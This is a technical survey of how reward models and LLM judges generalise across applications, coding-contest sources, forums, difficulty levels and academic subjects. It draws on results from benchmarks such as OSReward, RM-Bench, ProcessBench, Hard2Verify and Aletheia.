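|---|---|---|---|
| VLC media player | 20 | 90% | 65% |
| Operating system tasks | 26 | 73% | 88% |
| LibreOffice Writer | 26 | 73% | 73% |
| Chrome | 30 | 80% | 90% |
| Several applications | 36 | 94% | 86% |
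| All ten groups | 272 | 82% | 80% |

Changing the prompt shifts overall accuracy by only two points, but it changes which application scores lowest. VLC has one of the highest scores with the looser prompt and the lowest with the stricter one, where all seven errors are rejections of successful runs. Each VLC run counts for five points, so these scores are rough. Even so, testers who report a weak application should say which prompt they used, and they should retest each application whenever the prompt changes.

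The error analysis gives some reasons why applications differ. One agent correctly used the image editor GIMP to compress a picture to under 600 KB, but the screenshots never showed the file size, so no judge could have confirmed the result from them. On another task, the user wanted larger text, but the agent magnified the entire screen. The judge accepted this because it lacked information about Ubuntu's separate setting for text size. A better view of the screen could help with the GIMP task, but catching the Ubuntu error requires information about the software.

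The benchmark also includes a reward model that learned from a very narrow domain. World State Model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on 860 runs of 43 Chrome tasks. On the 272 Ubuntu runs its accuracy was 54.8%, below the 59.6% of the model it started from. Lin, Tan and colleagues blame the narrow training data. Splitting their results by application supports this only in part:

| Model | Success recall, Chrome | Success recall, other groups |
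|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12 of 16 (75%) | 58 of 123 (47%) |
| World State Model | 8 of 16 (50%) | 20 of 123 (16%) |

The starting model was already 28 points worse outside Chrome than in it. Training widened the gap to 34 points, but it mainly made the model reject more successful runs everywhere, including in Chrome. World State Model did better on websites, accepting 72.2% of successful runs on AgentRewardBench, according to figures quoted in *SeekJudge*. A developer who tested it only on web tasks would have had little warning that it would reject most successful runs in a spreadsheet or mail program.

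AgentRewardBench covers only websites and *CUARewardBench* covers only Ubuntu, so neither can confirm the ranking of platforms in OSReward. CUAStepBench, the test set that accompanies *SeekJudge*, covers five platforms, with 98 runs on Android, 75 on Windows, 43 on Ubuntu, 33 on macOS and 29 on the web. With so few runs on some platforms, it could reveal only large gaps between platforms. Its overall score also gives Android more than three times the weight of the web.

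The choice of test set also affects comparisons between judges. *SeekJudge* compares its 9-billion-parameter judge with an older one, CUAJudge, using F1, a score that combines precision and success recall. The new judge leads by 14.0 points on AgentRewardBench but by only 5.7 on CUAStepBench. The difference could come from the platform mix, or from selection, since CUAStepBench keeps only runs on which an earlier version of the new system was uncertain.

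### Coding-contest sites

For reward models that score text or code, the closest equivalent of a platform is the website the test items come from. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on problems from five sources. For each problem, a language model wrote 64 programs and the reward model chose one. The table compares how often the chosen program was correct with how often a random pick would be, for programs written by a smaller and a larger language model.

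| Source | Problems | Smaller model: random pick, reward model's pick | Larger model: random pick, reward model's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 307 | 62.8%, 61.9% | 75.4%, 73.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 66.2%, 68.0% | 74.7%, 74.9% |
| OJBench | 232 | 28.9%, 29.3% | 37.1%, 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 118 | 16.6%, 13.6% | 23.6%, 22.0% |
| CodeForces | 64 | 33.2%, 32.8% | 39.7%, 34.4% |

The reward model beat a random pick for both language models only on LiveCodeBench. A developer who tested on that source alone might conclude that the reward model helps slightly, and would miss that on CodeForces problems it did 5.3 points worse than choosing at random from the larger model's programs.

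The ranking of the five sources isn't reliable, because the differences depend on very few problems. On CodeForces, the reward model chose a correct program for 22 of 64 problems, while a random pick would average about 25. We can be more confident that the reward model was of almost no use on any source. Much better choices were possible. Ma and colleagues trained another model to write test inputs on which the candidate programs give different outputs, then chose the program whose outputs most often matched the majority. With 64 candidates, this beat random choice by 6.0 to 13.2 points on every source.

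The reward model usually picked worse programs when it had more to choose from. When it chose from 8 programs, its results ranged from 0.2 points below random selection to 1.5 points above. Moving from 8 to 64 programs lowered its score in eight of the ten comparisons, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong program that the reward model overrates.

Contest sources also differ in how well their tests catch wrong programs, the same problem checkers cause for computer-using agents. Ma and colleagues built the CodeForces tests themselves and took the other four sets from existing benchmarks. They found two programs that passed a benchmark's tests but gave different answers, 159 and 167, on the same list of seven numbers. The answer 167 breaks the problem's rules.

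Such errors can be common. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of coding problems, are wrong. In CodeContests, another collection, 46% of the passing programs use a correct method but run too slowly to pass the contest's human-written tests. If a reward model scores lower on one contest site than on another, the tester should check a sample of the labels from both before concluding that it is weaker there.

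### Forums as sources of training data

The source website can matter in training as well as in testing. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each of three forums: StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. Each model was trained on 800,000 pairs of replies to the same post, with the reply that had more net votes treated as the better one. All the models started from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. They trained a fourth model only on StackExchange's mathematics board.

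| Training source | Arena votes | Preference Proxy Evaluations, checked answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 71.6 |

RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each mean is a simple average of the five scores. The Quora and Reddit models have almost the same mean, which hides large differences between them. The Reddit model scores 8.0 points higher on RewardBench and 6.6 points lower on RMB.

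StackExchange was the best of the three forums on all five tests. Its range of subjects doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since the model trained only on its mathematics board did about as well. Human preferences may transfer from one domain to another, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but the Quora and Reddit models were also trained on human preferences and transferred much less well. The mathematics board has the same voting system as the rest of StackExchange and probably a similar culture of rewarding correct, complete answers, so how a site's users vote may matter more to a reward model than what they discuss.

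## Testing across levels of difficulty

Test cases can be hard in at least four ways. The hard cases in OSReward were mostly runs that human annotators disagreed about. Other testers call a problem hard if language models rarely solve it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models answer each problem 64 times and used the average share of correct answers as the problem's difficulty score.

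Even an easy problem can produce a hard comparison between a right and a wrong answer. The wrong answer may be nearly right, like a program that passes 80% of its tests, or it may look better than the right one. Most models can compute 17 × 24, but a reward model might still score a neatly formatted derivation that ends in 398 higher than a bare "408".

A reward model can handle one kind of difficulty well and another badly. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained code verifiers, which are generative reward models that pick the correct program from a list without running any of them. Two of their 7-billion-parameter verifiers, both limited to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning in training, swapped places between two hard test sets:

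| Verifier | Wrong programs nearly right | Programs with misleading edits |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanations | 38.6% | 52.2% |
| Long-form reasoning | 46.7% | 44.0% |

Random guessing would give 32% on both sets. Someone who tested on only one of them would pick the wrong verifier for the other kind of difficulty.

### Wrong programs that are nearly right

Venkatkrishna and colleagues started with 4,903 programming-contest problems, each with about 25 tests. Smaller and larger models from four families wrote solutions, and the researchers ran the tests on every program. They then made lists of two to five programs by the same model, exactly one of which passed every test. In an easy list, the wrong programs passed at most half of the tests. In a hard list, they passed 70% to 90%.

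The researchers trained every verifier on 50,000 easy lists from the smaller models and tested it on four sets. The first, the held-out set, has the same kind of list but different problems. The second uses easy lists from the larger models, and the third uses hard lists from the smaller ones. For the fourth, the researchers edited the held-out programs to make wrong ones look better or correct ones look worse.

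The full training recipe is reinforcement learning with three ingredients. The verifier reasons at length before its verdict, it learns from its wrong verdicts as well as its right ones, and it practises on fresh verdicts from its current version instead of a fixed dataset. These are the results for the largest verifier, with 14 billion parameters:

| Reasoning in training | Held-out | Larger models' programs | Nearly right | Misleading edits |
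|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form, up to 16,000 tokens | 88.0% | 83.7% | 66.8% | 83.7% |
| Long-form, up to 8,000 | 78.4% | 69.9% | 61.7% | 65.7% |
| Long-form, up to 4,000 | 73.2% | 65.0% | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| Short explanations, up to 4,000 | 63.5% | 55.1% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

The best verifier lost 4 points when the programs came from larger models and 21 points when the wrong programs were nearly right.

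Reasoning helped more than any other ingredient with nearly right programs. At the 4,000-token limit, long-form reasoning beat short explanations on this set by 5, 8 and 10 points for verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, respectively. Some of that gain could come from the starting models, which also differed. The largest verifier kept improving as the limit rose to 16,000 tokens, but the two smaller ones stopped improving on this set after 8,000.

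The other two ingredients made little difference on nearly right programs. When the 14-billion-parameter verifier learned from a fixed dataset, its average over the four sets fell by 6.7 points, but its score on nearly right programs rose slightly, from 66.8% to 67.6%. Learning only from right verdicts lowered the average by about 12.6 points and the score on nearly right programs by only 1.6. Training on the fixed dataset takes about a fifth as much compute per step, so a developer who tested only on nearly right programs would have good reason to choose it, but would lose about nine points on average across the other three sets.

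The small differences on this set are less certain than they look. The published margins of error are under one point, but the 3,000 lists come from only 137 problems, so the true margin could be as wide as three points. The held-out set also uses different problems, which could account for part of the 21-point drop.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also checked whether their test sets predict performance in use. Each of their 21 verifiers chose one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 newer problems. Random choices would be correct 15.6% of the time and perfect choices 26.2%, so the verifiers' results fell in a narrow range, from 16.6% to 24.8%. The difference was statistically significant for 37 pairs of verifiers, and average accuracy over the four test sets predicted the better verifier in 35 of those pairs. This supports using the average as a predictor, but it doesn't show whether the nearly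 right set alone would predict as well.

That set tests an idea from 2024 called easy-to-hard generalization. Research groups led by Peter Hase and Zhiqing Sun found that models trained on easy problems did surprisingly well on hard ones, which would be useful where people can't label the hard cases reliably. *Aletheia* supports a weaker version of the idea. After training only on easy comparisons, the best verifier did about twice as well as chance on the hard ones but still got a third of them wrong. The kind of difficulty also differs, because the 2024 work used harder problems and *Aletheia* uses wrong answers that are closer to right.

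A verifier can pick out the correct program without being able to rank the wrong ones. *Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) tested both skills with five programs per problem, spaced from passing almost no tests to passing all of them. On 378 Python problems, the reward model AceCodeRM-32B put the best program first 74.9% of the time but put the worst one last only 39.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This weakness hardly matters for best-of-N selection as long as one program is correct. It matters more in reinforcement learning on problems the policy rarely solves, because nearly all the answers are wrong and the policy can learn only from differences between them.

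### Wrong answers with better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines difficulty by how answers are presented. It has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o rewrote the answers so that each exists in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in the three normal ones, and the plainer style in the three hard ones.

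One reward model scored three answers to a question about what happened to Schrödinger's cat. It gave 4.48 to a correct answer, 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. Another reward model, FsfairX, was right on 84% of chat comparisons when both answers were short, but on only 2% when the wrong answer was detailed and formatted.

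| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| The same model with more training data | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The benchmark's best-known result, 46.6%, is one model's score on hard comparisons, though the abstract presents it as an average for leading models. That model had the best overall average, but it scored 28.4% on hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Several other models had hard scores above 50%.

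Strong reward models now do far better, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports for the last three models in the table. The gains are uneven, though. The Qwen3 and Llama versions were trained on the same 26 million pairs but differ by 16 points on hard comparisons. A model that does well here can also have other weaknesses. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), the Llama version led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard in early 2026 but picks the right answer on only 66% of that benchmark's prompts about following precise instructions.

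Comparing scores from different papers requires some care. InternLM2-20B-Reward has a hard score of 50.7% in *RM-Bench* and 62.8% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, perhaps because the benchmark changed or the model was run differently. This 12-point difference is too small to explain the rise from 46.6% to 93.5%, but it could easily reverse the ranking of models with similar scores.

A model can also score well on hard comparisons because it has the opposite bias, a preference for plainer answers. If it always chose the plainer answer, it would score 100% on hard comparisons and 0% on easy ones. SOLAR leans toward this pattern. It beats the 2024 Skywork model by 23 points on hard comparisons but scores 7 points lower on normal ones, where the styles match. The normal score is the better guide to whether a model recognises correct content, and the gap between the easy and hard scores shows how much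 style affects its choices.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, deliberately shifted this balance by giving some training pairs more weight than others. Their reward model's hard score rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while its easy score fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The normal score fell by 1.5 points. Although the overall average fell by only half a point, the model had become much less biased toward rich formatting, without getting better at recognising correct answers.

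Progress on style also doesn't guarantee progress on harder content. *Skill-RM* (2026) tests a judging system with two different language models inside it. With the larger model, the score on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, rose from 82.1% to 85.2%, while the RM-Bench score fell from 91.5% to 84.2%.

### From school arithmetic to olympiad proofs

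In mathematics, testers usually grade difficulty by the source of the problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to problems from four sources. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, MATH contains competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH go up to olympiad level. A judge or process reward model has to find the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none.

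The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a judge that does poorly on either kind scores low. A judge that passes 98% of sound solutions but finds the error in only 1% of flawed ones scores about 2%, although its balanced accuracy is near 50%.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
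| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The first two are process reward models. They score nearly the same on school arithmetic but more than 20 points apart on olympiad problems, so testing on GSM8K alone would hide the difference. Zheng and colleagues trained the second on step labels from people, and they suspect that other process reward models are weak because their labels were generated automatically. Part of Skywork's drop may come from the cut-off the researchers used to turn its scores into verdicts. They chose the cut-off that worked best on GSM8K, and it may be wrong for harder problems.

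Harder sources have longer flawed solutions as well as harder mathematics. These solutions average 5.3 steps on GSM8K and 8.6 on Omni-MATH, so a judge has more chances to choose the wrong step as the error. A correct final answer is also weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder sources. On GSM8K, 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers contain a wrong step, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

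Human experts disagreed more often on the hard sources too. For flawed solutions, the first three annotators agreed 67% of the time on GSM8K and 48% on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues added annotators until three agreed and dropped a solution if five weren't enough, which removed about 30% of all solutions. The benchmark therefore leaves out the cases that divided experts most, and judges probably score higher on its olympiad solutions than they would on randomly chosen ones.

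*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for proofs. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

On the task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify, while Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker models accepted almost everything. When labelling every step, the published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught 14% of wrong ones, while GPT-5 accepted 94% and caught 79%. The drop between the two benchmarks can't be attributed to harder problems alone, because Hard2Verify also used solutions from stronger models and graded more strictly.

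The prompt also affects these results. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to judge every step and took the first rejected step as the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error rose 10 points and Seed-OSS-36B's fell 12. A prompt tuned for an easier benchmark may not help on a harder one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) reports that a prompt optimised for ProcessBench did not improve Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify.

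This benchmark still isn't easy for newer models. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports step-labelling scores of 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the benchmark's original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, about the same as GPT-5's 85.8 a year earlier. Opus 4.6 missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

Wang, Singh and colleagues had three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, list errors independently, then combined the lists through either a debate or a judge that checked and merged them. The combination beat Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus. But in *Hard2Verify*, a majority vote over repeated quick verdicts from a smaller open model gave no real gain. This may be because a majority vote discards an error that only one copy found, while a judge can check it and keep it.

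*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) covers more advanced proofs and separates fatal errors from ones that an author could fix locally. At research level, even the reference labels start to come from model judges. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) has 398 challenges in theoretical computer science and counts a proof as correct if at least two of three GPT-5.5 verdicts accept it. One of the paper's authors checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. This is encouraging, but such a result would not be very surprising even if one in five accepted proofs were wrong. The check also covered only accepted proofs, so it can't reveal correct ones that the judges rejected.

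### Why harder cases are harder to judge

Judging could get worse as problems get harder because correct answers are rarer, solutions are longer, errors are subtler, or the judge can't solve the problem. These factors usually change together, but some experiments separate them.

When correct answers are rarer, a judge's acceptances are less reliable, even if its recall stays the same. For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers (success recall) and rejects 80% of incorrect ones (failure recall). If half of the answers are correct, 82% of those it accepts are correct. If only one in ten is correct, this drops to 33%.

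Zhou, Xu and colleagues removed this effect by measuring the two recalls separately, mostly on four correct and four incorrect answers per problem. Across mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, success recall fell steadily as problems got harder, while failure recall showed no clear trend. Success recall probably fell because a judge often tries to solve the problem itself, makes a mistake and then rejects a correct answer that differs from its own.

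How much a judge's own solving ability matters depends on the difficulty of the problem. In the same experiments, solving ability made little difference on easy problems. On medium problems, better solvers were steadily better judges, but on hard problems the relation was no longer linear. These experiments compared different models, so a model that solves more problems may be better at judging for other reasons.

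Pandit and colleagues report a more hopeful result. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judged their own solutions, and on most problems they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. But a judge that accepted every step would be right on exactly the steps that were written correctly, so the two shares would be equal. The result therefore shows that the models usually do better than accepting every step, but not that they can check proofs they couldn't write.

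Subtler errors mainly reduce failure recall. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges caught far fewer errors when a stronger model had written the answers. This fits the results on Hard2Verify, where strong models wrote the solutions and weak judges stopped catching mistakes. In *Aletheia*, the best verifier lost much less accuracy on clearly wrong programs from larger models than on nearly right programs from smaller models. Strong models' errors may therefore be hard to catch because they are small, rather than because of some other feature of how strong models write.

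None of these experiments isolates the effect of length. Solutions get longer from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, but too much else changes for the comparison to show how much length matters. A large drop doesn't require longer solutions, since the nearly right programs in *Aletheia* average 186 tokens and the held-out ones average 236.

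## Testing across subjects and task types

Length may also explain why the best type of reward model for mathematics isn't always the best for law or engineering. Lee and colleagues compared discriminative and generative versions of both outcome and process models in 14 subjects.

### Four types of reward model in 14 subjects

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. The researchers used 5,750 questions for training and 2,063 for testing. Every subject has 130 to 150 test questions, but the training set is uneven, with 500 questions on law and only 81 on history. The training data came from VersaPRM, an earlier process reward model, and contains about 15 solutions per question, written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, was given the correct answer and marked the first bad step in each solution.

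Lee and colleagues first trained all four types of reward model on mathematics solutions whose steps people had labelled. As in earlier research, the discriminative process model selected better solutions than the discriminative outcome model, and the generative models did better than both.

The ranking changed on the 14 subjects. The table shows how often each method found a correct answer among 16 solutions. Majority voting, which needs no reward model, picks the most common answer.

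| Writer of the solutions | Majority voting | Outcome, discriminative | Process, discriminative | Outcome, generative | Process, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

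The generative outcome model beat the next best reward model by 2.0 to 5.0 points, whichever model wrote the solutions. The two discriminative models finished within a point of each other in every row of the results table, so scoring each step no longer helped. The paper's description of the generative process model as uncompetitive seems a little harsh. It lagged when choosing from two or four solutions, but with 16 it beat both discriminative models on solutions by Gemma and the larger Llama.

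The table also includes a change in which model wrote the solutions, because all the reward models trained on solutions by the smaller Llama. On that model's solutions, the discriminative outcome model beat majority voting by 7.4 points. Its lead fell to 0.1 points on the larger Llama's solutions, where the generative outcome model still led by 4.0. But the generative model averages ten critiques per solution, and it took over 100 times as long as the discriminative models to score each solution.

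The generative outcome model had no notable weakness in any subject. The generative process model was less consistent across subjects, and it gained less over majority voting in those with longer solutions. The correlation between its gain and solution length across the 14 subjects was −0.61. The same correlation was −0.06 for the discriminative process model, +0.32 for the discriminative outcome model, and +0.40 for the generative outcome model. With only 14 subjects, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant, and only the generative process model's does.

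Lee and colleagues then tested the same reward models on three other exams: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law). The generative outcome model did best in science. In medicine and law, both generative models clearly beat both discriminative ones, and the generative outcome model beat the generative process model on SmolLM3's solutions and roughly tied with it on Gemma's. The medical and legal results cover only solutions from SmolLM3 and Gemma. The researchers excluded the other three solution-generating models because they did so badly on those exams, even compared with random guessing.

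Generative reward models may do better in specialised subjects because they need less training data. When the researchers trained each reward model on a single subject, the discriminative models became much worse at selecting answers in that subject. The generative models became only slightly worse, and in some subjects they improved.

### How errors build up over many steps

A process model that judges most steps correctly can still be unreliable on whole solutions. Suppose it judges 98% of steps correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that it judges every step correctly is 90% for a 5-step solution, 82% for 10 steps and 55% for 30 steps. To reach 90% on a 30-step solution, it would have to judge 99.65% of steps correctly.

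If a developer scores a solution by its lowest step score, these errors mainly hurt correct solutions. A single false alarm can cause a correct solution to be rejected, whereas a false alarm in a flawed solution still leads to the right verdict. Success recall should therefore fall as solutions get longer, and failure recall may even rise.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful, because a model that misunderstands a legal rule may misjudge several neighbouring steps. If its errors always came in blocks of three steps, a 30-step solution would behave like a 10-step one, and the chance of judging every step correctly would be 82% instead of 55%.

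False alarms also matter less when the reward model only has to choose among solutions. Suppose 8 of 16 candidates are correct 30-step solutions. If false alarms on different candidates are independent, the chance that all eight correct solutions get at least one is 0.2%. This may be why the discriminative process model matched the outcome model at choosing among 16 solutions but did worse when it had to accept or reject each one at a fixed cut-off.

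Lee and colleagues prove a more general result. They write the probability that a solution is correct as a product, in which each factor is the probability that one step is correct given that the earlier steps are. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the process model's error on the log scale is the sum of its errors on the T steps. Suppose that the step errors have an average variance of at least σ², that errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated, and that the covariance of closer errors is never below −ρ. Then

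expected squared log-error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

This bound grows in proportion to length unless neighbouring errors largely cancel. For example, if errors are uncorrelated with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the typical log-error is 0.2 after 4 steps and 0.5 after 25. An error of 0.5 makes the estimated probability too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6. Generative process models have a higher bound because sampling a critique adds variance at each step.

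For outcome models, the paper derives a limit on the error that doesn't depend on solution length. But the derivation assumes that the variance of the error doesn't grow with length, which is most of what it needs to show, and long solutions could also be harder to score as a whole. The better evidence comes from an experiment that grouped solutions by number of steps. Both process models got considerably worse relative to the outcome models as length increased.

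Process models also have trouble with solutions that recover from a mistake, because their training treats every step after the first wrong one as wrong. In ProcessBench, the set of step-by-step mathematics solutions, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Process models did especially badly on these. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the outcome models' results on these solutions but worsened the process models' results.

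Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the user needs. The test counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, but for a user who needs a valid proof, it may be right to reject a solution with a wrong step.

Outcome models could do well by memorising answers and ignoring the reasoning. To check whether they do, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. The models' accuracy dropped significantly, so they use the reasoning.

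### Noisy step labels and missing training examples

Having experts label every step is expensive in law or medicine, so the training data for the 14 subjects relies on a language model's labels. *ContextPRM* (2025) gives some idea of how uncertain these labels are. It used GPT-4o mini to relabel the same 84,098 training solutions under a stricter standard. The old and new labels agreed on the first bad step, or on there being none, for only 56% of solutions. The new labels marked an error in 25% of the solutions that the old labels had marked as entirely correct. Some of this disagreement is intentional, since the new standard also penalises steps that don't follow from the previous one.

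Lee and colleagues measured the effect of label noise by randomly flipping some of the human step labels in the mathematics data. The discriminative process model was very sensitive to the noise, while the generative models were more robust. Real labelling errors could be more harmful than random ones, because a labeller that misunderstands a legal rule may make the same mistake in every solution that uses it, and the reward model can learn that mistake.

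If the generative process model can tolerate noise, its weak results must have another cause. Lee and colleagues blame the way they filtered its training examples. A language model wrote critiques of the training solutions, and the researchers kept only those that matched the labels. A critique for the outcome model had to get only the final verdict right, while one for the process model had to match every step label up to the first error, which is harder for long solutions. The filter kept 51% of the outcome critiques and 28% of the process critiques overall, and 37% and 13.5% respectively in engineering.

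As a result, the generative process model was trained mostly on shorter solutions than those in the test. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which here is roughly the average number of steps you would have to add to or remove from each solution to make the two sets match in length. The distance was 3.1 overall, 12.7 in engineering and 0.6 in history. The model's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects with a larger mismatch (correlation −0.63).

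However, a follow-up experiment gives this explanation little support. When the researchers relaxed the filter, it kept 46% of the process critiques instead of 28%, and the mismatch fell by a third. Accuracy at choosing among 16 solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still far below the generative outcome model's 70.0%. Replacing about 60% of the step labels with ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash helped by a similar amount. Most of the mismatch remained, so it could still matter, but the correlation could also have another cause, because the subjects with the largest mismatches, such as engineering, chemistry and physics, also involve a lot of calculation.

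The change in ranking between mathematics and the 14 subjects may also reflect label quality, because the mathematics experiment used human step labels and the 14-subject experiment used automatic ones. Separating the effects of subject and label quality would require human step labels in subjects such as law.

### Training in one subject and testing in another

*ContextPRM* describes a process reward model that reads only the question, the previous step and the current step, whereas an ordinary one reads the whole solution up to the step it is scoring. Its labels reflect both whether the current step is true and whether it follows from the previous one. Its training started from a model that had already learned to judge mathematics.

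They tested the new model on nine subjects far from mathematics, including law, history and philosophy. They weighted each solution's vote for its answer by its reward score. With the new model's scores, this beat ordinary majority voting by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 points for VersaPRM and about 0.5 for process models trained only on mathematics. In mathematics, the new model was 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM. Outside mathematics, the new labels alone added 0.8 points over VersaPRM and the new input format alone added 1.1, but together they added 4.3.

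The developers also trained separate models on single subjects and tested them across subjects. The training set sizes in this table come from Lee and colleagues, who used the same data.

| Training subject | Training questions | Average gain over majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 498 | 3.6 points |
| Philosophy | 199 | 3.4 points |
| Health | 456 | 2.9 points |
| Physics | 500 | 1.7 points |
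| History | 81 | 1.2 points |

*ContextPRM* attributes the pattern to logic, arguing that psychology and philosophy teach reasoning that transfers, while physics and history mostly teach facts. It seems odd to call physics less logical than psychology, and there are simpler explanations. History had by far the fewest training questions. Physics is close to the mathematics that the starting model had already learned, so it had less to add. The amount of data can't explain everything, though, since philosophy did well with only 199 questions.

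One of the paper's examples also suggests that the new model relies on more than logic. In it, a solution names biotin as the vitamin the body needs for a process that breaks down fatty acids, but the correct answer is riboflavin. The new model scored the wrong step 0.01, while VersaPRM scored it 0.98. The mistake is factual, so recognising it takes some knowledge of biochemistry.

A reward model can do well in a new subject because of what it knew before its reward training. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained on Python programming questions judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. That accuracy may come from earlier knowledge, although it looks like impressive transfer from code to history.

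But other tests showed that such models hadn't learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions. In one, a prompt told the responder not to do something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it. The models often preferred the answer that disobeyed. Larger models did better on shifts between ordinary tasks, but on average no better on shifts designed to expose failures like this one.

Clymer and colleagues compared their reward models with a baseline that had no reward training and picked the answer that was more predictable under the language model. Across all the shifts, the LLaMA-30B reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of test examples but was right on only 66%. Tests of transfer between subjects should therefore include the untrained model. If it already scores 80% on history, a score of 84% after training on code is weak evidence of transfer.

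### Rewording compared with a change of subject

A reward model may handle a new subject but fail on familiar content that has been reworded, or the reverse. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tests both kinds of shift on explicit (ordinary) reward models and on implicit ones, which compute scores from answer probabilities. The researchers trained both types from the same six language models, using either chat preferences or mathematics solutions.

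| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Held-out chat, with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

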